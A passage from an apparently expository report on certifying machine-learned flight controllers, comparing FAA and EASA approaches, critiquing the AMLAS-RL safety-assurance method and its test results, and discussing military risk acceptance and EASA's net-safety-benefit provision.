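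The FAA works more case by case. When a company proposes something the existing rules don't cover, it and the FAA can agree on the requirements in an issue paper, which records the question and the agreed answer for that project. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and applying that experience to more demanding ones. Collins Aerospace's agreement on its altitude adviser is an early example.

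The roadmap allows for learning systems, which continue to learn in operation, as well as learned ones, whose training is finished beforehand. The evidence for a learning system would have to be updated after every change. EASA has avoided this difficulty for now by forbidding systems to learn in operation.

The American approach lets a company start sooner, without waiting for a complete framework. But an agreement about one altitude adviser offers little guidance to the developer of a learned autopilot. The FAA-sponsored research published in June 2026 still recommended new standards specific to AI, so this approach has not removed the need for common rules. The European approach should eventually treat applicants more consistently, although it has taken years and does not yet cover the systems that are hardest to assure.

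### A structure for the safety argument

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues at the University of York (2025) proposed AMLAS-RL, a way to organise the evidence for a reinforcement learning component, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They adapted it from AMLAS, an earlier York method for supervised learning. Its six stages are safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of a written argument that the component is safe, and if a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one.

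AMLAS-RL differs most from the original method in data management. A supervised learning project produces data sets at this stage, but an agent generates its own data as it trains, so developers instead write a training plan and a plan for their own tests. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see, so the developers cannot tune the agent to pass it.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They required the vehicle to succeed in at least 60 per cent of missions, keep its collision rate to at most 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

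| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' random starts | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The agent met all three requirements until the verification team started it close to the obstacle. It then missed two of them, and the researchers advised going back to the data management stage. This is a good argument for a separate verification team, because random starts had not revealed the problem.

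The results are less convincing than the method. The agent succeeded in 60.2 per cent of 1,000 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 57 to 63 per cent, so the developers had not shown that it met the 60 per cent requirement. The average time in unsafe zones is also a poor test of a limit that applies to each mission. If half the missions spent no time there and the other half spent 32 steps, the average would be 16 steps, but half the missions would have broken the limit.

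The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and used software to calculate the vehicle's chances of success and collision. The published formulas seem to contain a mistake. State 2 is a collision and state 3 is arrival at the goal, but the formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. As written, they would allow a vehicle that crashed in most of its missions to pass. The results fit the intended requirements, so the mistake is probably only in the text. On a real project, though, somebody would have to check the formulas as carefully as the calculations that use them.

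### Applying the stages to a learned loop

The Turkish loop agent is a useful test case for AMLAS-RL because its engineers described the training in some detail. They built it to help train pilots in a simulator, so they had no reason to write a safety case for a real aircraft. The table shows what such a safety case would still need.

| Stage | What a loop on a real jet would need | What is missing |
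|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The hazards, and the heights, speeds, weights and weather in which the agent may fly | A hazard analysis for the aircraft |
| Safety requirements | Limits on load, angle of attack and lowest height, with an acceptable failure rate | All of these |
| Data management | Evidence that the simulator matches the aircraft, and a separate team's test plan | A comparison with flight data, and the plan |
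| Model learning | A record of the reward, the settings and the rejected agents | The loop's reward weights and the results of failed runs |
| Model verification | Tests from difficult starting conditions, such as a slow or heavy aircraft | Failure rates and worst errors |
| Deployment | Tests on the aircraft's computer and in flight, with a log of faults | All of these |

The second row shows a weakness in the reward. Suppose the jet is diving vertically at 200 metres per second in the last quarter of the loop and pulls 5 g. It needs about 910 metres to level out, according to the pull-out equation used for the safety monitor. If it flies 10 per cent too fast but keeps to the target flight-path angle at every moment, it has to pull about 5.5 g and levels out 91 metres lower. The agent would still get the full reward for flight-path angle, which has most of the weight in the loop, and would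 lose reward only for speed.

Engineers could add height and load to the reward, but Imrie and colleagues warn against treating the reward as evidence of safe behaviour. The verification team would need to measure the lowest height and highest load in every test, whatever the agent's score.

Part of this evidence would be cheap to collect. About 3,000 simulated loops without a failure would put the failure rate below one in 1,000, by the calculation used for crash-free drone flights. At 30 seconds each, the loops would take 25 hours of simulated flight, which a computer could finish much sooner. The comparison with flight data would cost far more, because someone would have to fly an instrumented Hurjet through the manoeuvre at a range of weights and speeds.

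For deployment, AMLAS-RL includes a log of faulty behaviour that records whole sequences of states. The final command alone would not reveal why a loop ended too low, because the error may have occurred near the top, several seconds before any limit was close. Imrie and colleagues suggest that developers might then add an override that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, a form of run-time assurance.

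AMLAS-RL specifies what kinds of evidence developers should collect but not how much is enough. An authority would still have to decide that for each use. A failure rate of one in 1,000 loops might be acceptable for a cheap drone over an empty range but would be far too high for a jet with a student on board.

### Why military agents fly first

Military services approve their own aircraft, so a learned agent can fly on a fighter without meeting the civil rules. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, lets officials accept risks that engineers have not removed, and more serious risks need more senior approval. Airline passengers have no comparable way to weigh the risk of a particular controller, so the civil authority sets the limit for them.

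Test flights also expose few people to danger for a short time. Suppose an agent, with its monitor and safety pilot, would destroy an aircraft once every 100,000 hours. In a programme of 50 flight hours, the chance of losing the aircraft is about one in 2,000. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would lose about 30 aircraft a year at that rate. No civil authority could accept those losses, but a military service could reasonably accept the risk in the test programme, particularly if the pilot has an ejection seat and the aircraft flies over an empty range.

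An agent approved for testing still needs separate approval for operational use, and Colonel Valpiani saw no path to certification even after the X-62A's dogfights. An armed service might eventually accept an agent for combat at a failure rate that a civil authority would reject, especially on an uncrewed aircraft, but it would still need some estimate of that rate.

Civil applicants can learn from military methods more easily than they can use military results. The X-62A's record covers many successive versions of its agents, and officials have withheld part of it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes another source of experience in EASA's guidance, shadow operations, in which a system runs during real flights to collect data. If the agent only calculated commands while a pilot flew, an airline could gather millions of hours safely. But the aircraft would follow the pilot's commands,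 so, as in behavioural cloning, the agent would never experience the results of its own mistakes.

### Uncertain rules and the authorities' reply

Companies complain that uncertain rules deter them from applying for approval. Suppose a firm expects to earn $60 million from a product before paying for approval, which is equally likely to cost $20 million or $120 million. The average cost is $70 million, so the firm would expect to lose $10 million and would not apply. If it knew in advance that approval would cost $20 million, it could go ahead and make $40 million. Clear rules would therefore encourage some applications even if they were strict.

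EASA replies that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". To help with the uncertainty, it recommends early, non-binding discussions so that neither side gets a late surprise, and it wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. EASA also says it is already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for design features that existing rules do not cover. These projects concern systems that support pilots and controllers, so a developer whose agent moves the controls itself can take little reassurance from them.

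If a learned system would prevent accidents, delaying its approval means some of those accidents could still happen. Authorities have traditionally given applicants no credit for this safety benefit. EASA's June 2026 guidance includes a possible remedy called "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, subject to review by a special board.

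Suppose that loss of control causes ten fatal accidents in a certain amount of flying, and a learned controller would prevent five of them but cause one of its own. The total would fall from ten to six. This calculation works only if the applicant knows how many accidents the controller would cause, which is the hardest number to establish, and a lower assurance level would mean less evidence about it. EASA has limited this danger by setting a minimum level and refusing any reduction for catastrophic failures, so a learned flight control law on an airliner would still have to meet the full standard.
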